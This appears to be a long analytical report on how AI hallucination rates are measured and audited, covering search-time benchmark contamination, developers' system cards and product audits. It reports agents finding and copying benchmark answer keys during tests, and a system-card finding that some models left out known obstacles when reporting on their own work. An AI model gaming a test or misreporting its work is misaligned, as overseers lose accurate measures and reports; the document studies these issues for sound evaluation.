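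Logging the search results keeps more of the real web. The tester runs the product live, saves every query, result and page, and later replays them to another model. At 43 addresses per prompt, a 1,000-question test of ChatGPT would mean saving about 43,000 pages, which is feasible. But the second model may write queries that have no results in the log. ChatGPT averaged about three queries per prompt in the donated conversations. If each query had an 80% chance of matching one in the log, a replay would cover all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The tester can avoid this by giving the second model the saved pages directly, but then the test no longer measures how well the model searches.

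Answer keys go out of date even if the system stays the same. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically builds new questions from facts that have recently changed, and can sort them by whether the change came before or after a model's training data ended. This keeps the answers current and makes it unlikely that the model memorised them. But automatic methods favour facts that a program can extract, which are a narrow part of what people ask about. New questions also prevent testers from pairing results question by question across runs, so the smallest detectable change rises back to about 2.6 points. They also make it hard to tell how much of a change in score is due to the new questions, as with the autumn revision of AA-Omniscience. A tester can measure drift with a core of questions whose answers don't change, and measure current accuracy with a fresh set each time.

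Repeated live testing, as Full Fact does it, is the most realistic method because it includes the silent updates, new pages and ranking changes that users experience. It can show that a product got worse but usually not why, and nobody can rerun a past test under the same conditions. Adding a frozen test helps narrow down the cause. If the live error rate rises while the same model's error rate on a frozen collection stays flat, the cause is more likely to be the search engine, the web or the app's harness than the model's weights.

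### When the answer key is online

Researchers often publish their questions and answers so that others can check them. A model with search can then find the answer key during the test. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which the answers were in the training data, this can affect a model trained before the benchmark existed.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides the problem into three levels. At the mildest, the search results include an address containing the benchmark's name or a question number, which steers the agent towards the benchmark instead of the subject. At the second, the agent finds context from the test question, which can narrow the search. At the third, the page contains the answer, and the agent only has to copy it. One run can involve all three. For a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the agent might find a link to a file of trivia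 questions, recognise the question in it and read "1932" in the next column. Its answer would be correct but would not show whether the system can find a reliable page on the bridge.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured the effect of blocking such pages. They tested agents on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that is unrelated to Humanity's First Exam. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the answers in copies of the datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

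The effect on the overall score is small. A fall of 15 points on 3% of the questions would lower the overall score by 0.45 points, well below the 2.6 points needed to distinguish two independent runs of 1,000 questions. That drop could still change the order of two leading models that are less than half a point apart. The share of affected questions may be higher for agents that search more, or for older benchmarks that more people have copied.

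Blocking an entire site removes its legitimate pages along with the leaked answers, and losing either could lower accuracy. A tester can take the questions whose answers did not leak and run them with and without the block. If accuracy on those questions stays the same, the loss of the leaked answers is the more likely cause of the fall.

A blocklist cannot stop every leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by the countermeasure each kind defeats, which is useful for planning a test. For example, a copy on an unlisted site gets around a list of blocked addresses, and a paraphrase gets around a filter for a question's exact wording. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that an agent may also know the answer from training and search only to verify it. Blocking pages does not prevent this, but a closed-book run of the same questions would help expose it.

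Full Fact faces the same difficulty with its benchmark. In its trial earlier in 2026, some chatbots changed their answers after the charity's fact-checks appeared online. Its October report includes the questions and the benchmark answers, so a chatbot with search can now look them up. That may well help people who ask the same questions, but an improvement on those 22 questions would no longer be good evidence that the chatbot had become more reliable on others. Full Fact could measure that in a later report by using questions it keeps private until the test is over.

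## What do developers' system cards report, with and without tools?

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's own tests comes from documents called model cards and system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea, proposing that developers publish a short document with each model that covers its intended uses, the test data and metrics, and the results for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Such a program does one job, so testing the model was close to testing the product.

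OpenAI's 2023 "system card" for GPT-4 covered both the model and measures outside it, such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse. Despite the name, many results in system cards are for something closer to the bare model than to the deployed system. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested harmful requests without the product's safeguards to see how the model behaves by itself. A hallucination figure in a system card may likewise describe the model, the product or something in between.

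### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates with and without browsing. ChatGPT browses by default, but many API requests don't use browsing tools, so OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5 for both settings.

The questions came from two public sets, LongFact, which covers broad concepts and specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's earlier model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and another instance of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give these rates, in percent of claims:

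| Model | Concepts, off | Concepts, on | Objects, off | Objects, on | Biographies, off | Biographies, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

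On biographies, browsing cut o3's error rate by 76% and GPT-5 Thinking's by 73%, but o3 improved by 18.5 percentage points and GPT-5 Thinking by only 2.7. A business that switched from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking would have avoided about 20 false claims in every hundred without browsing, and about five with it. OpenAI's summary that GPT-5 Thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings is correct but does not show this difference.

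Without browsing, o4-mini got more than a third of its biographical claims wrong, the worst result in the table, but with browsing it did slightly better than o3.

The chart without browsing includes two models that answer without long reasoning. GPT-4o got 5.6% of its biographical claims wrong and GPT-5's fast version got 6.9% wrong, compared with 24.2% for o3. In 2025, a customer without search who moved from GPT-4o to o3, the newer reasoning model, could have had about four times the error rate on this kind of question. They could not have learned this from a card that gave only the results with browsing.

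### Real users' questions

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, this time only with browsing on. A language model with web access looked for errors in the answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results:

| Model | Claims with an error (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response |
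|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking could browse in both tests, but it got 4.5% of its claims wrong here, compared with 1.0% on biographies. The tests also used different graders, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole gap.

The share of wrong claims includes minor errors, while the share of bad responses counts only major ones. GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, and 4.5% of its claims were wrong. If the errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.955^7.5). Errors probably cluster in certain responses, which would lower that figure, but much of the gap between 29% and the published 4.8% must come from leaving out minor errors.

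The last column matters because a model can make fewer errors simply by saying less. GPT-5's fast version made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o. But wrong claims fell by a larger share, from about 1.0 per response to 0.6, so shorter answers explain only part of the gain.

The grader is the least reliable part of the measurement. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked, though OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the humans had missed. Even so, if the grader wrongly rejected 4% of true claims, that would account for nearly all of the 4.5%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves if the grader makes similar mistakes on each model.

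None of these figures is exactly ChatGPT's error rate, because a router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model, and smaller versions took over when users reached their limits. If the router sent one question in five to the reasoning model, and both models received a similar mix of questions, about 10% of responses would contain a major error (0.2 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 11.6 = 10.2). The real figure depends on the router's choices, which are visible to OpenAI but not to its customers.

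### Anthropic's scoring, applied to OpenAI's results

Anthropic's cards test factual recall closed-book and, like AA-Omniscience, give a net score of correct minus incorrect answers. The GPT-5 card gives the figures needed to calculate this score for seven models on SimpleQA without web access, so readers can see how much using a net score matters. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

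| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | −51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22 | 26 | −4 |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 11 | 31 | −20 |

o4-mini narrowly beats GPT-5 Thinking mini on accuracy. GPT-5 Thinking mini has the fewest wrong answers of the seven models because it declined to answer about half the questions. GPT-5 Thinking ranks first on Anthropic's score, and GPT-5 Thinking mini scores far above o4-mini.

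The net score treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right answer is good. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which beats the zero for declining whenever *p* is above 50%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable in a pub quiz but not in a pharmacy. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 90%.

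Closed-book tests are easy to repeat, and they show what a new set of weights has added to the model's memory. They also matter to customers who run Claude without search.

The tests that Anthropic's system cards report with tools on mostly measure capability. They include BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and Humanity's Last Exam. Both give credit only for correct answers, so declining to answer scores the same as inventing something. The comparison table on OpenAI's Astra launch page lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.4% on BrowseComp. That score doesn't show how much of the other 12.6% was honest admissions of failure and how much was confident falsehoods.

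### OpenAI's move to difficult cases

OpenAI's later publications gave less of this detail. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of one GPT-5 model, and its hallucination table gives results only for SimpleQA. The share of incorrect answers rose from 49% to 52%. If OpenAI used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, that rise is nearly three standard errors, assuming the two runs were independent, and is probably real. On a sample of 500, it would be about one standard error and could easily be chance.

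For GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, OpenAI still separated the two settings but gave only relative improvements. On questions about subjects such as medicine, finance and law, the new model's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than its predecessor's with web access and 19.7% lower without it, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*. Without the underlying rates, these percentages don't show whether search makes the model more truthful. If the old model's rates were 10% with search and 30% without, the new model's would be 7.3% and 24.1%, and search would greatly reduce hallucinations. But if the old rates were 30% with search and 20% without, the new ones would be 22.0% and 16.1%, and the model would hallucinate more often with search than without it.

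OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models added to ChatGPT that August, uses three sets of difficult prompts: a set representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access measured the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced both error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

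OpenAI chose difficult prompts because they make changes over time easier to detect, and it warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use. The choice is sensible, since easy tests stop showing differences once models score near the top. But OpenAI doesn't state in the hallucination section whether the models could search, so readers can't tell whether Sol's recall improved, its searching improved, or both.

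In September, the GPT-6 Astra card went further, using only user-flagged conversations in its hallucination section. The section measures the share of responses with any error and how often the model repeats the particular error that the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The section's text doesn't give the tool setting, the number of conversations or the grader.

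Flagged conversations are useful for testing because they contain mistakes that real people noticed, but they favour new models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those errors are on the same questions. If users flag all 100 of the old model's errors and the developer tests both models on only those questions, the new model gets 40 wrong and appears to have cut errors by 60%, although the two are equally accurate. The old model might not repeat every error, which would shrink the apparent gain, but the test would still favour the new model.

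In the August card, Sol improved about as much on the set of fact-heavy conversations as on the user-flagged ones, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The hallucination section of the Astra card has no such comparison. User-flagged cases are also the only entry under hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and was published on 26 October.

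OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. One of its main findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes this finding, citing the card's overview.

### A rate that changed twice in two days

The best-known hallucination figure for Astra comes from the launch page, not the system card. The page lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" without defining it, but it probably counts false claims about the model's own capabilities. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traces the figure through archived copies of the page.

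The first five copies of the page, from the afternoon of 3 September, gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m., around when most people could first open the page, gave 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening the figures were back to 4.2% and 12.2%. The brief change made Astra look nearly five times better than Sol instead of nearly three times.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. It described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, pointed out that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. They also complained that the system card gives barely any detail about the hallucination benchmark, not even the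 number of test items.

The missing number of items matters for OpenAI's explanation. With 200 items, a difference between 4.2% and 2% in two independent runs would be about 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable. With 1,000 items, it would be about 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance with much confidence. The rates for both models also fell together, which suggests a change in the setup or grading more than random variation. But OpenAI restored the less flattering figures within about a day, so the episode is weak evidence of a lasting attempt to make Astra look better.

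Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model and test settings often keep shifting until launch. Chen wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does this in the Astra card's change log, where it notes that on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. A similar note on the launch page would have cleared up most of the confusion.

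OpenAI discloses that the launch tests also differed from ordinary use. The figures are the best scores at any reasoning effort, and they come from a research environment or the API, where the system prompt and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT. Since August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" had also referred to two versions of the model, one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The launch page compares Astra with the older version, which is also the one in the API.

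### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Other large developers follow different habits again. The examples here are from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports that the model scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.8% with search and code execution. Because Google switched on both tools at once, the 8.3-point gain can't be credited to search alone. The card also gives a single score for FACTS, the Google benchmark suite that tests memory and search separately. A model could raise that score by remembering more or by searching better, and a reader would need to look up the separate scores to tell which.

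Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 lists scores for knowledge and reasoning but no hallucination rate. Meta released the model's weights for anyone to download, and in the card it advises developers to add safeguards rather than deploy the model on its own. Each business that adds them creates a different product. Meta couldn't have measured those products' error rates in advance, but it could have published the model's closed-book hallucination rate as a starting point.

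In its January 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the model answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. On a Chinese version of the test, R1 got 63.7% and DeepSeek-V3, a related model, got 68.0%. According to DeepSeek, safety training made R1 decline some questions, and it would have scored over 70% without this training. R1's lower accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it knew less than V3.

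### Why the figures don't make a league table

The table sets the main tests side by side. "Not stated" means that the developer's description of the result doesn't give the information.

| Test | Tools | Questions | Sample size | Measure | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, biographies | Off and on | Public set of notable people | Not stated | Wrong claims | o3 with web access |
| GPT-5, users' prompts | On | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Not stated | Wrong claims; responses with a major error | Model with web access |
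| GPT-5, SimpleQA | Off | Short factual questions | 4,326 in the full set | Correct and incorrect answers | Comparison with reference answers |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Not stated | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Not stated | Wrong claims; responses with any error | Model with web access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | User-flagged conversations | Not stated | Responses with any error; flagged error repeated | Not stated |
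| Anthropic's recall tests | Off | Factual questions | Varies by test | Correct minus incorrect | Comparison with reference answers |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Off and on | Very hard questions | 2,500 in the full set | Correct answers | Comparison with reference answers |
| DeepSeek-R1, SimpleQA | Off | Short factual questions | 4,326 in the full set | Correct answers | Comparison with reference answers |

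OpenAI also doesn't state in its hallucination sections whether the product's filters were on. This hardly matters for most factual questions, but it matters more for medical questions and for products such as Claude Fable 5, where a filter can route the question to a different model.

Reported hallucination rates can vary widely even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives GPT-5 Thinking a rate of 0.7% on broad concepts with browsing on and 40% on SimpleQA without it. If two companies each published one of those numbers, a buyer might conclude that one company's model was nearly 60 times more truthful than the other's.

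Even two cards that used the same prompts could mislead if they counted errors differently. Suppose one model writes 20 claims per answer and gets 2% of them wrong, while another writes five and gets 4% wrong. If the errors are independent, 33% of the first model's answers contain at least one error, compared with 18% of the second's, even though the first model gets a smaller share of its claims wrong. OpenAI adjusts its health benchmark scores for the length of the response, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. The Astra card describes no such adjustment for hallucinations, although longer answers also have more chances to contain them.

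To interpret a hallucination figure, a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the reasoning setting
- whether search and other tools were on, and which system prompt and filters applied
- where the questions came from, and whether someone chose them because an earlier model had failed
- the number of questions, and of claims if the rate is by claim
- what counts as an error, what the rate divides by, and how it treats refusals
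- who or what graded the answers, and how often people agreed with the grader

Most of this information fits in a sentence or two. For example, in August 2025, o3 with web access judged 1.0% of the claims in GPT-5 Thinking's biographies of notable people to be wrong when GPT-5 Thinking had browsing on, and 3.7% when it had browsing off. That example omits the number of biographies and how often people agreed with o3's verdicts, but a reader can tell what OpenAI measured and roughly whom it applies to. The launch page's "4.2%" for Astra comes with almost none of this information.

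## Should an auditor test the weights or the product?

System cards leave out much of what a reader needs, so outsiders run their own tests. An auditor with limited money has to choose between testing a bare model, which may be used in hundreds of products, and testing one product, including its search engine and instructions.

### The case for testing the model

If a model confuses two drugs with similar names, an auditor who tests the weights can find the fault once and warn every business that builds on them. Auditors who test products would have to find it again in each one. Testing the weights is also useful when they can be downloaded, because anyone can then run them without the developer's search engine, filters or instructions, and an audit of the developer's own app is a poor guide to what those users get.

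Closed-book results are also easier to compare, since no search index changes between tests. Good search can also hide a weak model. Suppose two assistants each answer 8% of questions wrongly, and both find sufficient context for 90% of questions. Model A is wrong 2% of the time with sufficient context and 62% without it. For model B, the figures are 6.7% and 20%. A product audit would find them equally accurate. If a law firm connects both to its own archive, where search finds sufficient context for only 60% of questions, A's error rate rises to 26% and B's to 12%. A closed-book test would probably have shown that A often guesses.

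### The case for testing the product

Engineers in other fields usually test a system where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The setting also affects how much harm a false statement does. Even if two assistants have the same error rate, a wrong closing time from a museum's assistant wastes an afternoon, while a wrong dose from a hospital's assistant could kill someone.

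Closed-book tests can also pick the wrong winner, as when search reversed the order of GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard.

The product can differ from the model even with search off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the developer API and the chat website. They switched off search, or told Gemini not to use it where no switch existed. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites across nine benchmarks. It fell from 49.9% to 46.0% on 200 questions from AA-Omniscience, and from 92.0% to 89.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode fell the most on AA-Omniscience, from 63.1% to 53.3%.

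These figures are shares of correct answers, so part of the fall on AA-Omniscience may come from more refusals rather than more false statements. The companies also don't reveal exactly which version answers on the website, so some of the gap could come from a difference between models.

The order of the seven systems hardly changed on these two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on each. That supports using API tests to compare how much models know, but not quoting the API error rate as the rate users experience. On other benchmarks even the order was unreliable, and the average correlation across all nine was only 0.52.

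An auditor also cannot simply add three or four points to an API error rate, because the gap between the API and the product can change direction from one model to another. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT, using a second model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, through the API as in the chat product. With GPT-5, the chat product did somewhat worse than the API. Research assistants copied the messages into the chat product by hand, which helps explain why there were only 14 conversations per condition.

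### Is truthfulness a property of the model?

The best-known argument against relying on model tests is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that most safety questions can't be answered without context. A phishing email, for instance, may contain only an ordinary request to click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

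In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. People can also misuse cars and medicines, but regulators still check that both are safe in ordinary use.

Only part of the argument applies to truthfulness. Whether an email is fraudulent depends on the page it links to, but "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923" is false whoever reads it. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice and write that studying models makes sense there. As an example, they cite an investigation in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly.

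Testing the bare model still misses some of the ways that truthfulness depends on context. For example, the legal drinking age depends on the user's country, which a product may supply but a bare model may have to guess. True statements can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false posts did.

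### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes auditing at three levels. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility. A model audit tests the trained model before anyone adapts it for a particular use, and truthfulness is one of the four characteristics the paper suggests testing. An application audit examines a product's purpose and its effects on people, and continues after launch.

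For truthfulness, the layers answer different questions. The last column gives the access that Mökander and colleagues consider necessary.

| Layer | Can answer | Can't answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the company measure errors properly, record changes and act on complaints? | How often are the answers wrong? | Staff, documents, training records |
| Model | What does the model know, and does it decline when it doesn't know? | Does search correct its errors or add new ones? | Model parameters and training data |
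| Application | How often do users get false or unsupported answers, and what happens as a result? | Which part caused the error? | Often only the ability to ask questions |

Each audit is meant to inform the others. The model auditor gives a list of the model's weaknesses to the application auditor, who checks whether the product's designers allowed for them. Records of what went wrong in use go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer acts on them. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every provider but use application audits selectively.

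They suggest TruthfulQA for the model audit and warn that a strong score doesn't guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field, which is a good reason to audit products used in medicine or law. But the limited access they recommend for applications isn't enough to audit a search product, because questions and answers alone rarely show whether the search or the model failed.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) finds the same gap in audit practice generally. Most auditors examine either the model alone or the finished product as a black box, and overlook the filters, retrieval and instructions in between. Different companies often control these parts, and each can usually see only its own. Open weights don't solve this, because the surrounding software can stay hidden.

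In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the main unit of an audit. They warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the overall risk. For example, an auditor might approve a company's flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere, or the company might replace the search provider a week after the audit. Their framework is for severe harms and excludes incidents such as invented citations in a textbook. A truthfulness auditor can use their methods but would need different priorities.

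### What product audits have found

One of the largest audits of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real audience searches. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy, including misquotation (20%), and missing context (14%).

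The table shows the percentage of each assistant's answers that had significant problems. The last column comes from the EBU's counts and excludes the separate question about quotations.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Its lead over Perplexity on factual errors could easily be chance, but its lead over ChatGPT is about three standard errors if the answers are independent. An answer without any direct source counted as a significant sourcing problem, so many of Gemini's failures were answers that readers couldn't check but that weren't necessarily false. Gemini did misquote people more often. Journalists found significant quotation problems in 20% of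 its answers that contained quotations, compared with about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity and 4% for Copilot.

For the BBC alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The organisers had to choose the questions further in advance the second time, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. This may explain some of the improvement.

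The audit also differed from ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks. Ordinary users may get answers from worse sources than the journalists did.

A more serious limit is that the audit had no human baseline, such as journalists' short answers to the same questions mixed in with the assistants' answers. Sourcing aside, raters found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A journalist's short answer to the trade question might have drawn many objections too. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove that interest.

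The broadcasters saved the answers and the addresses of cited sources, but not everything the assistants retrieved, so they can't tell whether Gemini found the right article and failed to link to it, or never found it. NewsGuard's audits and Full Fact's daily questions have the same limitation.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures to argue for stricter rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test, so the figures now describe an old product.

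An earlier audit, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), tested only citations. The Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools often answered wrongly when they should have declined, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

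The Tow Center used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The articles were therefore findable, but the test can't fairly compare Google with the AI tools, because it excluded excerpts on which Google failed. The results also aren't error rates for ordinary questions, since few people use a chatbot to identify a quotation. Unlike the EBU, the Tow Center deliberately included publishers that blocked AI crawlers, and declining to identify their articles may have been the right response.

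### What access an auditor needs

A paid account is enough to count errors. To explain them, the auditor needs the company to provide:

- fixed versions of the weights, harness and search settings for the length of the test, or a record of every change
- logs of each query the model wrote, the pages that came back and the passages that reached the model
- switches for search, other tools and filters, so that the same question can run with and without each
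- the production instructions, including any differences between free and paid versions

The auditor also has to confirm that the version being tested is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of the audited model and looking for it in the deployed one. As another check, the auditor can send some questions from ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as the auditor's, in case it gives known auditors better service.

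Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and includes API access to several versions, with safety classifiers on and off. The next takes at least several months and adds internal records, staff interviews and the ability to remove every safeguard. The upper two involve years of oversight or continuous checks for deliberate deception. A truthfulness audit of one search assistant probably needs little more than the lowest level, as long as the auditor also gets the search logs and the real instructions.

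If the company refuses to help, the auditor can build a copy of its chatbot. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) consider this reasonable when the auditor knows which model the chatbot uses but can't query the chatbot automatically or afford to test it by hand. Their example is Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot whose underlying model was public and whose instructions a tester might be able to extract.

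But a copy may be a poor guide to the original's error rate. When Wang and colleagues added published approximations of the companies' system prompts to their API tests, the average accuracy gap between the API and the website shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These averages ignore the direction of each gap and cover five systems, so they are larger than the 3.4 points above.) However, the prompts made the API's answers vary from run to run about as much as the website's.

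### A worked audit of one search assistant

Suppose a company runs a search assistant for questions about consumer rights. It uses model A and is thinking of replacing it with model B. Its production instructions tell the model to be brief and always give a direct answer. The auditor writes 500 questions and runs each in eight set-ups, combining either model, search on or off, and either the production instructions or a plain request to answer accurately. These invented figures are the percentages of answers that are wrong:

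| | Search off, plain | Search off, production | Search on, plain | Search on, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 38 | 10 | 16 |
| Model B | 18 | 34 | 9 | 15 |

The auditor then puts the 500 questions to the live app, which gets 19% wrong. A consumer adviser answers 100 of them with an ordinary search engine and ten minutes for each, and gets 6% wrong. Graders don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer. The useful comparisons are:

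| Comparison | Wrong answers (%) | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, search off, plain | 30 and 18 | Which model knows more or guesses less | 1,000 answers through the API |
| A with search off and on, production | 38 and 16 | How much the product depends on search | 1,000 answers, plus storage for search logs |
| A with plain and production instructions, search on | 10 and 16 | What the instructions do to accuracy | 1,000 answers and access to confidential instructions |
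| A and B, search on, production | 16 and 15 | Whether users would gain from the new model | 1,000 answers and engineers to install B |
| A's test set-up and the live app | 16 and 19 | Whether routing, filters or other hidden parts matter | About ten hours of queries, and permission to automate them |
| Live app and adviser | 19 and 6 | Whether people would do better without the app | About 17 hours of the adviser's time |

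The ten-hour estimate is based on the limit that Wang and colleagues set themselves, 150 queries every three hours. They note that a company's terms of service may restrict automated use of its website. Grading takes the most time. People would need about 333 hours to grade the 4,000 answers from the eight set-ups at five minutes each. If an AI judge graded them all, people could check 400 of them in about 33 hours.

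Averaged over all four conditions, model B is 4.5 points better than A. In the product it is only one point better, or five questions out of 500. If 45 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right when B replaced A, the standard error would be √45, or 6.7 questions, so the five-question gain could easily be chance. Most of B's advantage in the closed-book test came from declining when it didn't know, and the production instructions discourage that.

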